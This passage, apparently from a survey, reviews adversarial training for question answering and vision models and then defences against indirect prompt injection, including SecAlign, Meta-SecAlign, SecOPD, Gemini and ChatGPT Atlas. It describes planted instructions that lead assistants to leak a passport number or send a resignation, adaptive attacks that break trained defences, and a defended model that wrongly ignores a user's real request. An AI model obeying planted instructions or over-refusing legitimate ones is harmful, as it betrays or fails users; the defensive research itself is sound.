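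Wrong labels could add to the problem. Suppose writers highlight a wrong answer for 5% of their questions, and BERT fails on all of these and on a quarter of the rest. Mislabelled questions then make up $0.05/(0.05+0.95\times0.25)\approx17\%$ of the questions counted as fooling BERT. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and rejected unreliable writers, which reduces this effect but can't remove it.

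### Repeated rounds against an improving model

Kaushik and colleagues' writers faced the same model throughout, so they could keep using any trick that worked. Retraining the model between rounds removes the incentive to repeat old tricks, because they no longer earn a bonus. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes three such rounds for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text.

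Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on the same task. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and collected 550 new statements per round from each of three groups. One group wrote without a model, one against a fixed RoBERTa, and one against a RoBERTa retrained after every round. By round 20, the last group was writing statements such as "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", about a passage on the family of the physicist Michael Faraday.

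The test consisted of about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model, and people scored 93.2% on it. For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy with that data then levelled off, while accuracy with the adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. Training on data from the group with the fixed model gave an accuracy between these two.

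This answers part of the objection from the randomised study, because the gain appeared on a test that nobody had written to defeat a model. But the test used the same ten passages as the training data. On two established test sets with other texts, all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy as no new training. The evidence also applies to question answering only by analogy, since giving a yes-or-no judgement about a statement is simpler than finding an answer in a passage.

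Greater variety seems to be one reason for the improvement. The third group's statements contained 25,600 distinct pairs of adjacent words, compared with 23,300 in an equally large sample of ordinary statements, and they resembled each other less. They also had fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the statement, without the passage, guessed correctly 75.4% of the time on ordinary data and 69.7% on the third group's, still well above the 55% it would get by always choosing the more common label. The figure was similar for the group with the fixed model, at 69.3%, so retraining the opponent probably wasn't what reduced the shortcuts.

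The third group's data also helped ALBERT, a newer model that was not used in the collection. ALBERT reached 85.8% after training on this data and 83.1% after training on ordinary data. The 2.7-point gain is about half of RoBERTa's.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, because people take longer to write and check them. They still consider adversarial examples better value, since a developer whose model has stopped improving gains little from more ordinary data. Ordinary examples are probably the better choice for someone who can afford only a few rounds of data collection.

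### Machine-generated adversarial questions

A program that imitates the human writers can produce far more questions for the same money. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and other researchers trained BART on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and 10,000 SQuAD questions. Their system has three main steps:

1. One model marks words in a Wikipedia passage that could serve as an answer.
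2. BART writes a question for each candidate answer.
3. Six question-answering models try the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree on an answer, that answer becomes the new label. The system discards the rest.

Step 3 keeps many questions that existing models can already answer, even though they are written in an adversarial style. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest this needn't matter, because their random sample worked as well as the questions that fooled the model.

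The researchers trained RoBERTa on 314,811 generated questions and then on the human-written data. In a live test, they also assigned new crowdworkers at random to one of four models and paid a bonus for each confirmed failure. The last column averages the failure rate over workers so that a few prolific writers don't dominate it.

| Training data | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | Questions that fooled the model in the live test (%) |
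|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7 |
| + human adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6 |
| + 314,811 generated questions | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| + 1.5 million more, on other passages | 57.8 | 12.3 |

Which data helped most depends on the test. Human adversarial questions doubled the F1 score but barely reduced how often new writers fooled the model. The generated questions added only five points of F1 but halved the failure rate. The fixed test probably exaggerates the gain from the human questions, because it contains only questions that a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa answered wrongly and so concentrates on that model's faults. New writers can look for whatever faults remain, which makes the live test closer to an adaptive attack. The rise from 8.8% to 12.3% in the last row could be partly chance, and it isn't reflected in the F1 scores.

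Generated questions also improved scores on nine of the twelve other test sets. The paper reports no significant drop on the remaining three, although the largest version lowered F1 on TriviaQA from 70.8 to 65.5. Generated questions could not entirely replace human-written ones. On the questions written against BERT, the best model trained only on generated data scored 58.7, while a model trained on human-written data scored 65.3.

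As training makes a model harder to fool, writers need more attempts to collect each new example. At a failure rate of 17.6%, a writer needs about six attempts for each question that fools the model, and at 8.8% about eleven. Developers can recover some of this effort by also training on the questions that didn't fool the model.

### Questions about pictures

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied the procedure to photographs from COCO. Workers questioned the winning model of a 2020 competition until it failed or they had made at least ten attempts. Other people then confirmed that the model's answer was wrong and that the question could not be answered without the picture. A confirmed failure took about five attempts and just under four minutes on average. One of the 28,522 questions is how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie. The correct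 answer is four, but the three models whose answers are shown for this example gave one, one and two.

People answered 91.2% of the test questions correctly. The competition winner scored 10.3%, but a second copy of the same model, trained from a different starting point, scored 26.6%. The question writers may therefore have learned weaknesses specific to the winning copy, although the second copy may also have scored higher because Sheng and colleagues tuned it on questions of this kind. Most other models scored between 25% and 29%, about the same as a text-only model (26.9%). The best model, which could read text in images, scored 33.5%.

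Generic adversarial training didn't help. The large version of VILLA, which uses it, scored 25.8%, compared with 26.9% for UNITER, a similar model that doesn't.

Sheng and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the validation questions, which raised VisualBERT's accuracy from 28.7% to 33.1% and ViLBERT's from 27.4% to 32.9%. These gains are small compared with the gap between the models and people, and much smaller than the gains in reading comprehension. Better training data can't give a model an ability it lacks altogether, such as reading small print. Without a VQAv2 score for the fine-tuned models, we can't tell how the training affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

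Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, built a second set over several rounds and found that people without special expertise could easily write questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Li and colleagues recommend in their supplementary material that developers report VQAv2 scores alongside scores on the human-written questions. Without both, a developer can't tell whether a gain on difficult questions made results on ordinary ones worse.

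### Current models and other tasks

These training experiments all date from 2020 and 2021, and none trains a current language model on examples that people, or other language models, wrote to fool it. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) tests large language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 on a more recent collection, but does not train them on it. A competition produced 399 questions, which an expert then edited and filtered. Teams of trivia experts answered the questions in tournaments against the models, to check that the questions were hard for models without being hard for everyone.

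None of these collections covers summaries or captions. The procedure would be considerably slower for summaries, because someone has to read both the source and the summary to find a false statement, whereas a program can compare a short answer with the words the writer highlighted. The writer would also have to supply a correct summary as the training target. Captions are easier to check, because a person can quickly see whether a picture contains a surfboard. But writers can't create a new photograph as easily as a new question, so they would have to find a misleading picture or edit one.

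## Attacks on finished defences and reports from deployed systems

Several defences in the experiments so far, such as Jia and Liang's retrained model and the FARE encoder, looked much weaker once the attack changed. Real attackers can exploit this by choosing their attack after the developer has finished the defence.

### What a sound test includes

A test that reuses the training attack can't distinguish a robust model from one that has learned the attack's giveaways. A convincing test needs four things:

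- held-out attacks, since most of Si and colleagues' models resisted little beyond the attack they had trained on;
- adaptive attacks, from someone who knows the defence and has time to work on it;
- clean scores on several kinds of ordinary task, because the damage in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment barely showed on questions from the original source;
- a check that the expected output is still right, because a summariser that never changes its output would pass every test for oversensitivity.

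In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke published defences of language models and found that those with almost no successful attacks on public test collections were often among the easiest to break. They recommend giving the attacker plenty of computing power, since a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors isn't secure. They also recommend having people attack the model, as well as programs. Attacks can fool the automatic judges that count successes, so Nasr and colleagues checked their results by hand. A thorough test that fails to break a defence still doesn't prove that it is secure.

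Testers need to run both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on a defence and report the worst result, because adaptive attacks are not always stronger. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks against eight defences. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, possibly because the defence made the search for an attack harder without making the model safer.

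### Instructions hidden in documents

Summarisers and question-answering assistants may obey a sentence in a document as though the user had written it. This failure matters most when they read documents written by strangers. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. The user asks the model to explain a term in a short text about biodiversity, and the text ends with an instruction to append the sentence "The season that comes after autumn is winter." A vulnerable model explains biodiversity and then adds the sentence.

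Security researchers call this kind of hidden instruction indirect prompt injection. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is not the attacker. The instruction changes the model's task, whereas distractors and false passages mislead it about facts. The damage depends on what else the model can do. If it can only write summaries, the worst result is a bad summary, but if it has access to the user's email, it might forward private messages.

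The weakness exists because a language model reads the request and the document as one sequence of text and doesn't reliably separate them. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1,054-case benchmark in which hidden instructions succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about one time in four.

### Training a model to prefer the user's request

One early defence, StruQ, puts the user's request and the document in separately marked fields. It trains the model on documents that contain a planted instruction, each paired with the right answer to the user's request. This is the simple form of adversarial training, with the examples generated in advance.

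In *SecAlign*, Sizhe Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this form works less well for text generators than for classifiers. When a classifier with two classes makes the right one more probable, the wrong one becomes less probable. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so raising the probability of the right one may hardly affect the probability of the one the attacker wants.

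SecAlign therefore trains the model on both. For each document with a planted instruction $x$, it has an answer to the user's request, $y_w$, and an answer to the planted instruction, $y_l$. The loss is the full version of DPO, the preference method that other researchers used against unfaithful summaries:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

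Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model in training gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the starting model gives to it. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. SecAlign sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so if training lowers the log probability of the wrong answer by 30 and leaves that of the right answer unchanged, the loss falls to 0.05. In a test on Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the wrong answers to about −140, while SecAlign reduced it to about −300.

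The training data needs no human labelling. A program takes two entries from a public collection of instructions and answers, and inserts the second entry's instruction into the first entry's document. The first entry's answer then serves as the right response, and the second's as the wrong one.

In the first tests, attacks that search for the most effective wording succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Training had used only two simple kinds of planted instruction, so the models had not seen these attacks before. SecAlign didn't lower the quality of ordinary responses, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but it lowered two related models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by two to three points.

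However, the test was narrow. It used 208 documents, every planted instruction was to output the word "Hacked", and an attack counted only if the response began with that word. A model that answered the user first and then obeyed the document would have passed. A broader test, with about 9,100 different planted instructions, suggested that the defence was weaker when the instruction appeared in an unfamiliar position. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time when the instruction was at the end of the document, where it had always appeared in the training data, and 11.0% of the time when it was at the start.

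Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that a larger model trained on injected instructions at the end of its input had learned to ignore the last instruction it received, even when that instruction came from the user. This was the same position shortcut as with Jia and Liang's appended distractors, but it did more harm here because assistants usually receive the developer's general instructions first and the user's request after them. When a user asked the trained model to read a file and adjust a rent payment accordingly, it returned an empty response.

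Meta-SecAlign uses a remedy similar to AddSentDiverse, putting about half of the planted instructions at the start of the document. It also takes both the right and wrong answers from the model's own earlier output, so that training doesn't push the model towards another system's style. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with the two attack columns coming from different test sets. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that require tools.

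| Training | Fixed attacks that succeed (%) | Gradient-based attacks that succeed (%) | AgentDojo tasks completed (%) | Web tasks completed (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.1 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 67.7 |
| SecAlign | 12.4 | 53.8 | 6.2 | 45.9 | 65.4 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 4.0 | 47.1 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 67.6 |

SecAlign had almost destroyed the model's ability to use tools, which the earlier tests of general ability did not measure. Most of the recovery came from varying the position of the injected instruction in the training examples. This raised the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5% when both versions were trained on self-generated answers. The undefended model completed only 59.8% because it often failed to call its tools properly. This improvement over the undefended model was specific to this model. On three others, Meta-SecAlign lowered the AgentDojo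 score by one or two points.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model could still treat an instruction as ordinary text. When asked to paraphrase sentences such as commands without carrying them out, the undefended model did so correctly 19.8% of the time and the defended model 78.9%, so the training had not taught the model to skip over anything that looks like a command. In 11,000 XSum articles with several planted instructions each, the attacks' success rate fell from 52.9% to zero.

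A harder case is a document whose directions the user *wants* the assistant to follow, as in the rent request, where the assistant has to act on the landlord's notice. *RAISED* (2026) criticises preference training for consistently pushing the model away from following instructions in retrieved text while giving it much less reason to use legitimate guidance there. The risk is overstability, which a test made up only of malicious instructions would not detect.

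### What adaptive attacks did to trained defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the twelve relied on training. Two of these, StruQ and the jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers, failed in every case tried. The third, Meta-SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

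Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of weak attacks also failed. They think training gives meaningful robustness only if it searches for new attacks as the model changes, as Mądry and colleagues' min-max procedure does, and that even then the model is robust only to the kinds of attack included in the search. SecAlign's developers had considered such a search but estimated that it would take thousands of GPU hours even for a small dataset.

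These are worst-case results, and they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The human attackers, for example, were more than 500 competition participants, and the group counted as successful if any one of them broke a defence. Still, 2% and 96% are so far apart that the lower figure is of little use to anyone who expects determined attackers.

Peng and colleagues suspect a different weakness in the training. DPO labels a whole response as good or bad, but the response about biodiversity and winter is mostly good with one bad sentence. Their method, SecOPD, scores each token (a word or part of a word) separately. The model in training writes a response $z$ to the document with the planted instruction. A frozen copy of the starting model then receives the same request with the clean document, and scores each token $z_t$ that the first model wrote:

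$$A_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid \text{clean document}, z_{<t}) - \ln \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{altered document}, z_{<t})$$

Here $z_{<t}$ is the response so far. Training makes tokens with a positive score more probable and tokens with a negative score less probable. Suppose the response has finished explaining biodiversity and continues with "The season". If the model in training gave "season" a probability of 0.5 but the frozen copy, which isn't shown the planted instruction, gives it 0.001, the score is −6.2. The word "winter" later in the sentence might score close to zero, because by then both models give it a high probability. Training therefore mainly corrects the point where the response goes wrong.

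The next table compares SecOPD with earlier training on Qwen3.6-27B, a language model from 2026. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that gives each response a single score. PISmith is an adaptive attack that trains a separate attacking model against each defence. The last column shows the average score on seven tests of general ability.

| Training | Fixed attacks (%) | Simple adaptive attack (%) | PISmith (%) | AgentDojo, fixed attack (%) | General ability (%) |
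|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 26.7 | 88.1 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9 | 5.5 | 94.0 | 5.5 | 88.5 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 2.3 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 83.0 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 88.1 |

Meta-SecAlign's row shows that attacks described as "adaptive" can differ widely in strength. The simple adaptive attack did less damage than the fixed ones, while PISmith did nearly as much damage as it did to an undefended model. In the PISmith figures, an attack counts as successful if any of ten attempts works. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 9.0% would correspond to about 1% per attempt, and 94.0% to about 25%.

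SecOPD's result is impressive because the method, like SecAlign, trains only on simple planted instructions. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the view that training must include the strongest attacks. But Peng and colleagues ran the tests themselves, with one strong automated attack and no human attackers. The AgentDojo figure comes from a fixed attack, and results from fixed attacks proved misleading for Meta-SecAlign. Peng and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and they expect that future attacks may break their model.

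The defended model also fails in odd ways that its average score for general ability doesn't show. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved. Faulty reasoning caused only four of the defended model's failures, while in 20 cases the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Shi and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5. In their main scenarios, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation, and a planted instruction tries to make it pass on private information. The training data came from a three-step process:

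1. Generate varied conversations with different tools, histories and made-up private details.
2. Use automated attacks to find planted instructions that an existing model obeys.
3. Have the model answer again with an added warning about private information, and keep only the responses that carry out the user's request and ignore the planted one.

Developers then fine-tuned the model on these responses and added reinforcement learning. They left the calendar tool out of the training data to test whether the defence would carry over to it. These are Google DeepMind's own figures for the share of adaptive attacks that obtained a passport number. The first two attacks use natural language, and the third searches for strings of unrelated words.

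| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points, which the report gives as about 47%. The strongest attack on the calendar tool was almost unaffected. The defence looked much stronger in a non-adaptive test on 1,799 prompts, where the success rate of attacks built against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had run only that test.

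They also report that the training didn't noticeably harm general ability, and cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's high score on a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. The score shows that a very good model can include such training, but not whether the model would have been better without it, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways and there is no published version of 2.5 without the adversarial data. For the same reason, part of the fall in successful attacks could have other causes. Greater capability alone is an unlikely explanation, since the team found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

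OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which an attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a planted instruction and tries it on a simulation of the Atlas browser agent. The attacking model receives the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the instruction and tries again. Developers then train the agent against the attacks that work and use them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The report gives no success rates, but it includes a demonstration in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation instead.

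This is closer to the min-max procedure than SecAlign is, because each round attacks the current model. OpenAI had already given all Atlas users a model trained this way when it published the post. Yet OpenAI describes prompt injection there as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, a report for *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) writes that the admission raises the question of whether AI agents can ever operate safely across the open web. The OECD entry *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classes the problem as a hazard because there were no reports of specific harm.

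A developer with millions of users can learn things that controlled experiments can't show, such as which attacks people really try and whether a defence keeps working as attackers change their methods. OpenAI says it can feed the attacks it sees back into its training. But outsiders can't reproduce the reported results without the training data, and companies have commercial reasons to present their products as safe. To measure the effect of the training itself, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the adversarial data and one without, and publish both models' scores under the same attacks.

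Google DeepMind's published figures are for text only, and OpenAI's post gives no figures, so neither report shows whether adversarial training helps an assistant that describes pictures, for instance for blind users. The Meta-SecAlign paper mentions a later attack that hides instructions in images and succeeds against a model trained with the paper's method.

### Limiting what a document can trigger

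Both companies present adversarial training as one layer of protection among several. Google DeepMind's strongest evidence for this comes from the calendar test. With training alone, TAP attacks still succeeded 94.6% of the time. With a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, they succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the warning. That protection may not last, since Nasr and colleagues broke two other prompt-based defences more than 95% of the time. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to.

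Layered defences help most when the layers fail independently. If a model obeys 10% of planted instructions and a separate filter misses 20%, only 2% would get past both, provided the failures are unrelated. But an adaptive attacker looks for instructions that defeat both at once. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time, and combining several safeguards didn't stop them. They still think filters are worth having, because filters block careless attacks with few resources.

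The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey instructions in the document, and to restrict what can happen when it does. CaMeL, a design that Shi and colleagues recommend alongside training, treats the model as an untrusted component. Another approach processes outside text in a separate context that can't alter the assistant's core instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* judges this effective, but notes that it makes the system more complex and less able to combine information from different sources. OpenAI applies the same principle on a smaller scale by advising users to stay logged out of websites if the task allows it, give narrow instructions, and check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email.

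Such limits don't depend on predicting the attacker's wording. If an assistant can't send email while it reads a stranger's document, nothing in that document can make it send one. The drawback is that people want assistants that read a message and then act on it. Limits on actions also don't protect the text an assistant writes, since a planted sentence can make a summary misleading even if the summariser has no tools.
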